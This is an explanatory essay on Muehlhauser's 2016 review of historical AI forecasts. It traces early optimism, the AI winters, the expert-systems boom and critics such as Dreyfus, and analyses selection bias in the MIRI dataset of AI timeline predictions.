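# Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review of past AI forecasts and what it implies for AI timelines

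## What did the 2016 review ask, and what did it find?

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, looked at whether history supports the view, held by many people, that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because enthusiasts have over-hyped AI again and again. Researchers have published forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence since the 1950s. Several founders of the field wrongly expected it within a few decades, and funding and interest later fell in slumps known as AI winters.

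Luke Muehlhauser wrote the review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The organisation was investigating the potential risks of advanced AI and wanted better AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when some advanced level of AI will arrive. A funder that expects such systems in fifteen years has reason to pay for different work than one that expects them in a century, so a funder needs to know whether past hype is a good reason to push every forecast back.

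Muehlhauser had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011. On 12 October 2015 he published a first survey of the evidence, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, which covered expert surveys and extrapolations of computing power. His answer to the title's question was "very little", and his own 70% confidence interval ran from about 10 to 120 years. With so little evidence, the record of earlier forecasters was worth examining, and he added a section on it in May 2016. He put the supporting quotations on a separate page, which is the review itself, and last updated that page in September 2016.

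The milestone in both documents is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Muehlhauser took the term from a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who defined it as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That definition leaves open details such as which professions count and how much the AI can cost, so Muehlhauser offered a stricter one. His HLMI is a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, each at least as well as the median worker paid to do it. It needs no more than six months of training and can cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.

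The cost ceiling is deliberately high because the definition concerns what a machine can do, not whether anyone would buy it. Muehlhauser noted that someone interested in the job market might instead ask about 70% of occupations at the cost of human workers. Past forecasters almost never specified such details, so the review repeatedly uses the phrase "HLMI (or something like it)", and much of the work consisted of deciding what an old forecast was predicting.

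His method was informal. He read or skimmed several histories of AI, then tracked down the original sources of many published predictions so that he could read them in context. He also tried to imagine how he would have judged the field at various points, had he been alive and making forecasts of his own. He presented the results as impressions, and said he would be curious whether other people who read the same material would come away with the same ones. There were five:

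- Hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, although later writers commonly exaggerate some of the best-known predictions.
- After about 1973 few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility, in part because many had learned from the failure of the early optimism.
- The second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was more about expert systems than about HLMI. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task.
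- The main collection of individual AI forecasts is not very diverse, since about 70% of them come from three groups of people.
- Muehlhauser could not tell whether the critics of the time would have persuaded him, though he guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have.

The claims about the 1970s and 1980s bear most directly on the lesson, because it depends on over-optimism having recurred. Repeated over-optimism would look more like a habit, and would give more reason to distrust the next forecast than a single bout, which could be the mistake of a young field.

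### The retreat after 1973

The trouble began before 1973, in machine translation. Three US government agencies had funded about a decade of work on it, and in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Language and Machines* (1966), usually called the ALPAC report, the committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect." It cited a test in which people reading Russian physics papers in raw machine translation worked 21% more slowly than readers of a human translation and had 29% lower comprehension.

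The committee also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration beside recent output, and the older sentences were easier to read. The 1954 team had worked with simple, selected text, and ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging". This is a small example of how a demonstration can mislead forecasters. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objected that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, which had to translate unprepared text.

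Muehlhauser quotes the claim in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook that the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. This is slightly overstated. Hutchins agrees that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but he lists projects that continued, one at Wayne State University until 1972 and another at the University of Texas until 1975. Some government-funded projects had also closed before the committee reported.

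In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, for his personal view of the field, which he formed over two months. His survey appeared with comments from other scientists in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He wrote that most AI researchers admitted being disappointed with the field's achievements over twenty-five years. He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster, so a method that works on a toy problem soon runs out of computing power. He found that programs succeeded only when their designers had built in a lot of detailed human knowledge about one particular subject.

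Some scientists still named dates. Lighthill mentioned letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, or that machines could exceed human intelligence by 2000. He wrote that, faced with such claims, one may be wise to "compare the predictions of the past against performance". Muehlhauser examined this argument more than forty years later. He also reports a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists from the same year as Lighthill's remarks. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

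Historians disagree about whether an AI winter followed, and Muehlhauser described the disagreement without settling it. Some date the first winter from about 1973, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reduced its AI funding and Lighthill's report gave the British government grounds to end support at all but two universities. Russell and Norvig put the "dose of reality" between 1966 and 1973. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered explosive growth there and found a more sober mood only when he returned as a graduate student a few years later.

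Later work casts further doubt on the winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh (2023) counted members of the main American computing society's special interest group on AI. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, a period usually described as the darkest. Haigh also thinks it unclear whether Lighthill's attack had much effect abroad. The Council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress had independently barred DARPA from paying for research without a direct military use. Any cuts fell hardest on the elite laboratories, whose people later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynotes. This matters for the review because Muehlhauser relied heavily on histories that draw on those people's recollections.

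But Muehlhauser's claim was about what researchers promised, which membership figures don't measure. A field can triple in size while its members stop promising human-level machines. He had better evidence for his claim. Daniel Crevier, another historian of AI, wrote that older researchers realized in the 1970s that their schedule had been far ahead of reality, and that some later warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. Nilsson recalled that AI shifted in that decade from general problem-solvers to expert programs, partly because general systems had proved "very hard" to build. Haigh does not dispute that the early researchers had badly overestimated their methods.

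The weakness here is the lack of direct evidence from the time. Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey on the question until 2005. Evidence of what experts privately expected in 1976 or 1979 has to come from memoirs or from the scarcity of published predictions, and researchers may have learned to keep quiet about dates without changing their minds about them.

### The boom in expert systems

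AI came back into fashion in the early 1980s because some of it began to make money. The best-known case was R1, also called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It turned a customer's requirements into a workable configuration of computer parts. According to Haigh (2024), in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a "knowledge engineer" built such expert systems by interviewing specialists, writing their know-how down as rules, running the rules on test cases, and going back to the specialists whenever the program made a mistake. R1 began with 480 rules. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

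In 1981, the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The American and British governments responded with their own programmes.

Muehlhauser said the evidence was mixed on whether the enthusiasts were excited about human-level AI or about useful software, though he leaned toward useful software. Two articles in *Fortune*, both by the same journalist, show why he hesitated. In the 1982 article, the journalist began by ranking genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. Muehlhauser guessed that this was an unfounded hook, because the rest of the article is about the difficulty of getting even simple programs to work. It ends with Patrick Winston of MIT worrying that "romantic expectations" would lead to another great disappointment. In the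 1984 article, the journalist reported the view of Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two prominent AI researchers, that expert systems rested largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

Judgements made without explicit criteria, like the one about the hook, are hard to check. Editors pick openings that readers will find exciting and at least faintly believable, so the 1982 article is some evidence that people were talking about human-level AI at the time, even if the experts in it were cautious.

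Two other pieces of evidence favour the narrow reading more clearly. First, the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of HLMI from between 1971 and 1992. Hans Moravec made two of them and David Waltz made the third, and both worked from trends in computing power, not from anything that expert systems had achieved. Second, specialists in expert systems themselves distinguished more general programs from those in practical use. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) described an ambitious class of programs that would apply general principles and common sense across many subjects. They wrote that these programs were usually too slow for large practical problems and were used only for research at the time.

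The Fifth Generation planners, however, did not think of their goal as narrow, and neither did Doug Lenat. In the mid-1980s, Lenat was working on Cyc, a project to give a computer enough everyday knowledge that it could learn the rest by reading. Haigh reports that Lenat estimated the groundwork would take about 2,000 person-years. Lenat had substantial funding, and his goal was much closer to HLMI than to configuring computer orders.

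### The warning of 1984

AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" during this boom. In August 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University chaired a discussion at their American association's meeting in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the full discussion. McDermott spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. He sketched a worst case in which the big government programmes fail, every start-up goes under, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

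Muehlhauser treats the panel as a sign that senior researchers remembered the 1960s and didn't want a repeat. That is fair, but the transcript is less gloomy than his reading suggests. McDermott thought that neither the worst case nor a milder version of it was likely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail and government funding to continue. John McDermott, another panelist and the designer of R1, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the field. His reason, which supports the narrow reading of the boom, was that people might talk about computers that could do anything, but their expectations were modest when he asked how a program could help in their own work.

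Schank had met a different sort of customer, a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems and believed that such a system already contained everything a person knows. Vendors in the exhibition hall appealed to customers like him. A reporter for the Alicia Patterson Foundation quoted a brochure in which one company claimed "We've built a better brain", then went straight on to promise shorter waiting times and lower staffing needs. *Machinery of the Mind* quotes another vendor at the same convention as saying that artificial intelligence had "finally come of age". Much of the salesmanship of the time seems to have worked this way, with vendors using the language of human-level AI to sell products that did one job.

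Two remarks from the panel also complicate the claim that experts said little about HLMI after 1973. Schank recalled telling a colleague around 1974 that he could do what he had promised within ten years. Ten years later, he had not done it. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said that even five years earlier, in about 1979, AI people "used to go around talking about how they're going to clone" the human mind. These are offhand memories, and Schank never said exactly what he had promised. But both men were there, and their remarks suggest that the old optimism faded more slowly than Muehlhauser's summary implies.

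The 1980s boom still ended in an AI winter. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems shrank as companies found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones. Haigh notes that by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. The 1980s therefore belong in a history of AI hype. But if Muehlhauser read the period correctly, people were overrating the near-term value of expert systems, which is only indirect evidence about forecasts of HLMI. The record would then contain one clear wave of failed HLMI predictions rather than two.

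Muehlhauser called the investigation short, "necessarily incomplete and non-systematic", and said that it had focused on the earliest years of AI. The 1970s to the 2000s still needed a more thorough study, so his conclusions about the retreat and the expert systems boom concern a period he had examined less closely. His sources often gave funding figures, but he did not compile them. He also did not have time for Margaret Boden's 2006 history of the field, which he thought was perhaps the most substantial he had missed, and he left open whether her account would fit his impressions.

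## How wrong were the early predictions, and could an outsider have known?

Muehlhauser examined most closely the years before 1973, which produced the forecasts that people still quote to show that AI researchers over-promise. Some of these forecasts were as wrong as their reputation suggests, but he thinks later writers have exaggerated the hype in two famous cases.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

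In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he made four narrower predictions for the next ten years, which Dreyfus (1965) quoted in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. A computer would be the world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and a computer would write music that critics found beautiful. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

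Dreyfus checked on progress two years before the deadline. The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, in 35 moves. A leading reviewer had praised another program for proving a theorem about isosceles triangles in a way that mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, in about 300 AD. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

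The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good made four forecasts in eleven years, so his are the easiest to follow over time.

| Year | What Good expected | When | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine with a baby's latent intelligence, then an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at all intellectual work | More probably than not before the century's end | Up to 35 years |
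| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 years (14 to 34) |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date from 1978 to 1994, so the wait grew by half, from 16 years to 24. The comparison is rough because he described the milestone differently each time. His 1965 statement gives a probability rather than a best guess, and is consistent with either date. His 1959 estimate is weaker than it looks because it applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on" but not certain.

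His reasoning in 1962 shows where the optimism came from. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about the last million of those were spent on humans, so he thought the hard part would be matching a small lizard. Matching a baby would then take many times the money, and matching a baby Newton only slightly more. He put the cost at between about $50 million and $5 billion.

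Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. Because he said "may", the prediction is hard to call false, though no machine had done it when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

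The evidence about John McCarthy, the other leading optimist, is second-hand. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser guessed that in the early years McCarthy expected much the same as Simon and Minsky. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that such a machine would need conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", a range that is almost impossible to get wrong but not much help for planning.

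Many early researchers were confident partly because they believed that playing chess well required the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered chess would reveal principles that applied everywhere. Some also thought they would find out how people think within a few years. Others were more cautious. In a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little military thinking on their own before 1980. Until then, people and computers would have to work as partners, and Licklider said the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

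### Two quotations that may mislead

The most quoted early forecast is probably Simon's claim in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Simon listed rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

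This reading is weaker than it first appears, because people can have a comparative advantage even where machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or repair two engines, while a person can process five invoices or repair one engine. The machine is faster at both, but each engine it repairs leaves 50 invoices undone, compared with five for the person, so a firm with few machines should leave the repairs to people. Simon himself separated what machines could do from what would happen to jobs, beginning his sentence about the first with "technologically" and his sentence about the second with "economically".

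Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI also sets economics aside, because its cost ceiling is high. HLMI could easily exist in a world where people still drive the earth-movers because machines are expensive. A better argument for his reading is that Simon never said how well the machines would do the work, and a machine that could do every job, but only badly, would fall short of HLMI. In context, Simon clearly wasn't predicting that nobody would have a job in 1980, but he still seems to have made a very strong claim about what machines would be able to do, and it was wrong.

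The other case is a November 1970 *Life* profile of Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this was a bit wishful and commonly said they needed 15 years.

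Minsky protested when the article came out and wrote a rebuttal, according to two histories that Muehlhauser consulted, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Others in the story complained too. Darrach opens by describing how he followed Shakey down a corridor and watched it use a ramp to push a block off a platform. The robot could do this, and the institute had photographed it doing so in 1969. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the laboratory was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. He also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

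Some of Darrach's errors can be confirmed without eyewitness accounts. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but the historian Daniel Crevier noted that it could barely get along a straight corridor.

These errors don't prove that Minsky was misquoted, since a careless reporter can still quote someone correctly. But his denial is more believable because he seems to have made it immediately, years before the forecast could fail and embarrass him. Three to eight years would also have been a much shorter forecast than the "within a generation" he himself had published in 1967.

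Minsky's later account of what he did believe is harder to accept. He said in the 1997 interview that he had shared McCarthy's view that success might take from four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981, and the range seems inconsistent with the passage he wrote in 1967.

The rebuttal might show whether Minsky objected to the dates, the wording or the whole conversation. Muehlhauser asked in 2016 whether anyone still had a copy. None seems to have appeared online since, though one may survive in an archive. Writers still use the article as evidence. The opening paragraph of *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites it as an example of the claim that AI is "just around the corner".

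### What the sceptics said

Most early papers on AI contain no forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that many researchers may have doubted that progress would be fast but had less reason to write about it than the optimists did. He could examine only the few doubters who published, and their work varied a lot in quality.

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published one of the earliest critiques of AI in 1961. He argued that machines could not be intelligent, mainly because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why machines couldn't be. Muehlhauser found Taube so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a similar argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas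 tacitly assumes that a real program is more like a perfect reasoner, which instantly proves everything provable, than like a person.

Hubert Dreyfus made a far better case. He criticized symbolic AI, then the main approach, which tried to build intelligence out of hand-written rules and symbols. Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had succeeded quickly at first and then stalled. Pattern recognition had started late, without any easy successes, and had soon stalled too. He explained the stalls by arguing that programs could handle the parts of a task that someone could spell out step by step, and that people do the rest in another way.

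Dreyfus used chess as one of his examples, quoting a player who first noticed that an opponent's rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player couldn't have found the rook by checking every possibility. Dreyfus thought that the whole board influences a player from the edge of attention. Programs had no equivalent, so they had to search through the moves one by one, and the number of possibilities grew too fast.

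Dreyfus found a similar gap in the General Problem Solver, a program that Simon's group had designed to imitate human reasoning. To let it plan, the programmers sorted twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential. Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the part that took insight, and that people had done it before the program started.

Dreyfus borrowed an example about language from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation. In a story about a child looking for a toy box, readers who see "the box was in the pen" know at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. To give a machine the same ability by hand, someone would have to list an endless number of such facts, and the machine would have to search the list for the relevant one. Dreyfus concluded that success with simple, explicit problems was no evidence of progress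 toward everyday intelligence, and wrote that if it were, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon.

Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics. Some histories described Dreyfus as badly misinformed, and a critique of computer science by a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger didn't sound promising. After reading the original report, Muehlhauser thought that its criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that many of the replies misrepresented it in ways anyone could detect by checking. He didn't have time to write out why he found it so impressive.

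How accurate the verdict is depends on what Dreyfus meant by "digital computer". He often wrote that such machines could not do something, and Muehlhauser takes him to mean digital computers running symbolic programs. Dreyfus gave this reading some support when he conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, though he thought the calculations would take far too long to be practical. But he also wrote that a digital computer, by its nature as a discrete machine, cannot cope with real ambiguity, and that progress in areas such as natural language would need "computers of an entirely different sort". Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, now translate and resolve ambiguities on ordinary digital hardware. Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would not soon lead to human-level AI, but he was wrong if he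 meant his claims to apply to digital computers running any kind of program.

He also underestimated how much progress computers would make in chess. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he dismissed Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess as "muddle". Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play an MIT chess program, and Dreyfus lost. The champion programs of later decades relied heavily on the kind of search that Dreyfus thought would stop yielding progress.

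Claude Shannon was a more obvious person for an outsider to trust, as he had founded information theory and helped to organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field of AI. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said that computers did long calculations easily but struggled with pattern recognition, judgement and insight, and that such problems might require a new type of machine. In 1963 he predicted remarkable advances over the next ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to guide a search. But he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks in that period unless neuroscience had a breakthrough. The networks of the day had a few thousand cells at most, while he put the number in the brain at ten billion. He thought the question of what to do if machines became smarter than people was "a long way in the future".

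John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, spoke on the same panel. He was head of research at Bell Labs but said he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the assumption that computers would stay as they were. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point. Minsky then offered some bets, including that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that with more memory a 704 could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

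It was a good question, since Minsky had attached no dates to his bets. But the exchange is only modest evidence of what an ordinary outsider could have done, because Pierce ran one of the world's leading laboratories and was used to judging other people's technical promises.

### Would an outsider have believed them?

Muehlhauser guessed that his view of the field in the 1950s or 1960s would have depended on how long he studied it. If he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thought he might well have believed them. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to estimate the pace of progress, as an analyst for a funder might, he thought he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He considered this especially likely after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

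Muehlhauser's figures for the hours are guesses about his own mind, and he gives no calculation for them. He also notes that the period was unusually favorable to forecasters. Governments paid for long-range prediction at institutes such as RAND, and the best-known research on how badly experts predict came decades later.

Hindsight is the larger difficulty. Muehlhauser admits that he will never know how Dreyfus's report would read to someone unaware of the next fifty years. He might not have understood it, might have assumed that the experts had an answer he couldn't see, or might never have read it. Hindsight also affected his choice of reading, because in 2016 he knew which sceptics had turned out to be worth reading. An analyst in 1965 would have had to find Dreyfus and Shannon without that knowledge, and might have read Taube first and concluded that the sceptics had no good arguments.

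Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about what anyone could have known. They compared Dreyfus's predictions with those in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, in which McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. They write that the Dartmouth predictions should, by all reasonable measures, have been much more reliable than Dreyfus's, but Dreyfus's turned out to be more reliable.

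They give their reasons in *AI prediction case study 1*. The organisers were the nearest thing to experts the field could have had, and some had built working computers or programming languages. The proposal divided the problem sensibly and recognised many of the difficulties. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody yet had good reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. A critic in 1955 would have had no solid grounds for calling the project unfeasible, but could have said that the early successes might be the easy ones, or that a machine with 73,728 bits of memory was tiny beside a brain. In *AI prediction case study 2* the same researchers classify Dreyfus's critique as non-expert judgement supported by philosophy and by comparison with other cases, which makes it sound much less trustworthy.

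Their contrast is a little too simple, because the Dartmouth proposal gave no date for human-level AI. It promised a significant advance on "one or more" problems, and people could argue about whether the summer workshop produced one. The two documents are also ten years apart, which explains much of the disagreement with Muehlhauser. In 1955 an outsider had little to go on except the reputations of the people involved. By 1965 some short-range forecasts had passed their deadlines, and Dreyfus had collected several. In 1957 one researcher had promised a machine that could read a whole page at a glance in about two years. In 1960 another had written that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. Neither happened, and an outsider could have checked this without following the philosophy. These failures were a good reason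 to distrust the optimists' dates, but they didn't show whether human-level AI was thirty years away or a hundred.

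## What can a collection of old forecasts show?

Muehlhauser used a collection of public predictions, known as the MIRI dataset, to look for patterns that a few famous quotations can't show, such as what forecasters in general expected and whether each generation repeated the last one's mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, including 95 about when human-level AI would arrive.

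Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single date. If a forecaster gave a range, they used its midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, they used that year. Many statements required judgement. For example, "within about 100 years" probably means much the same as "in about 100 years", but taking the midpoint turns the first into a forecast of 50 years.

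The forecasting project AI Impacts later edited the collection and coded it differently. For each statement, it recorded the latest year the forecaster implied AI was still unlikely, the earliest year they implied it was likely, or both. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the medians of those dates are 2033 and 2037, compared with 2030 under the older rules. The typical forecast therefore doesn't depend much on the coding.

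AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, even after adding some that the searchers had missed. It removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that weren't about general AI. It also removed some entries because of how the searchers had collected them. In one case, researchers had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The original dataset included the "within 70 years" answers as predictions of 70 years and left out the rest, so the entries reflected the question more than the group's opinion.

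### Whose forecasts they are

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 remaining forecasts by who made them. He counted five from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971, and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. He labelled the remaining 29 "other".

These figures add up to 75, not 65. The three named groups contain 46 forecasts, which is 71% of 65 and matches his statement that they make up about 70% of the collection. So the figure for "other" should probably be 19.

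The futurists talked to each other on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or corresponded with people who did, so their forecasts are unlikely to be independent. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson and the historian Richard Carrier. But Kruel asked them all roughly the same questions within about two years, so their answers are more like one small survey than 23 separate publications.

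The searchers also had ties to both groups. They worked for MIRI, which had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser thought that people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. In his own reading, he came across several missing forecasts that should have been in the collection. He also noted that the searchers had often relied on secondary sources, which he had frequently found to differ from the originals.

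The collection has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, which Muehlhauser used as evidence that the expert systems boom was not about HLMI. The narrow search weakens that argument, because people who knew the futurists of the 1990s best could easily have missed predictions in the trade press of the 1980s. Three forecasts are also too few to show how opinion changed after the early optimism failed.

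### Failed forecasts and the rest

By 2012, the dates given in fifteen of the original 95 predictions had passed without human-level AI arriving. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between when each of the fifteen was made and its predicted date, and found an "uncanny similarity" to their charts of the other predictions. They concluded that recent forecasts probably had the same biases and errors as the failed ones.

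If this were right, it would be a strong reason to distrust current forecasts. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that the inference suffers from selection bias, meaning that the cases one sees are not typical of all cases. A thirty-year forecast takes twenty years longer to fail than a ten-year one, so at any given time the known failures include too many short forecasts.

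A simple example, adapted from AI Impacts, shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that AI has not arrived by the end of 2010.

| Year of forecast | "In 10 years" | "In 20 years" | "In 30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed in 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 |
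| 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 | Open until 2030 |
| 2010 | Open until 2020 | Open until 2030 | Open until 2040 |

Three groups of ten-year forecasts, two groups of twenty-year forecasts and one group of thirty-year forecasts have failed. The failed forecasts were for an average of 16.7 years ahead, compared with 20 for all forecasts. Someone comparing these averages might conclude that forecasters had learned from their mistakes and become more cautious, although opinion never changed.

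If opinion stays the same over time, failed forecasts should predict shorter waits for AI than the full set does. If the two sets look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, recent forecasters must have chosen short waits more often than earlier ones did. AI Impacts remarks that a difference between past and present forecasts would seem to be good news if the past ones were bad, but a shift toward shorter waits would do little to reassure someone worried about over-optimism. Comparing fifteen failed forecasts by eye is also too rough to establish either similarity or change.

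The bias matters less when the forecasts' time horizons are short compared with the time between forecasts. In the MIRI dataset, both periods are around twenty years, so the bias can't be ignored.

The fifteen failures are also less independent than they look, since they all result from nobody having built human-level AI by the predicted dates. Until someone builds it, a forecast can prove too early but not too late. A list of failed predictions compiled before then will make forecasters look over-optimistic even if many of them were too cautious.

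Another of the paper's findings was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts expecting AI in 16 to 25 years. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were counted in both groups.

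In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but still thought that experts were poor at predicting AI timelines. He pointed out that they disagree widely, many of their past predictions were false, and people rarely develop expertise at tasks like this one. Forecasters of human-level AI, for example, get almost no feedback. He did not mention the resemblance between failed forecasts and the other forecasts.

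Armstrong later redid the chart with forecasters sorted by field. About 54% of predictions by researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. He warned that the data were extremely sparse.

The collection gives little support to another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI.

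### Early and late forecasts

Comparing old forecasts with new ones, including those that haven't yet failed, directly tests whether forecasts have changed. AI Impacts did this and found that all six statements from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

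That calculation treats the six as independent, which exaggerates how surprising the result is, because the early AI scientists were a small group who influenced each other. When Minsky made his 1961 prediction, he said he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed with him. Still, the result fits Muehlhauser's view that the early optimism was unusual.

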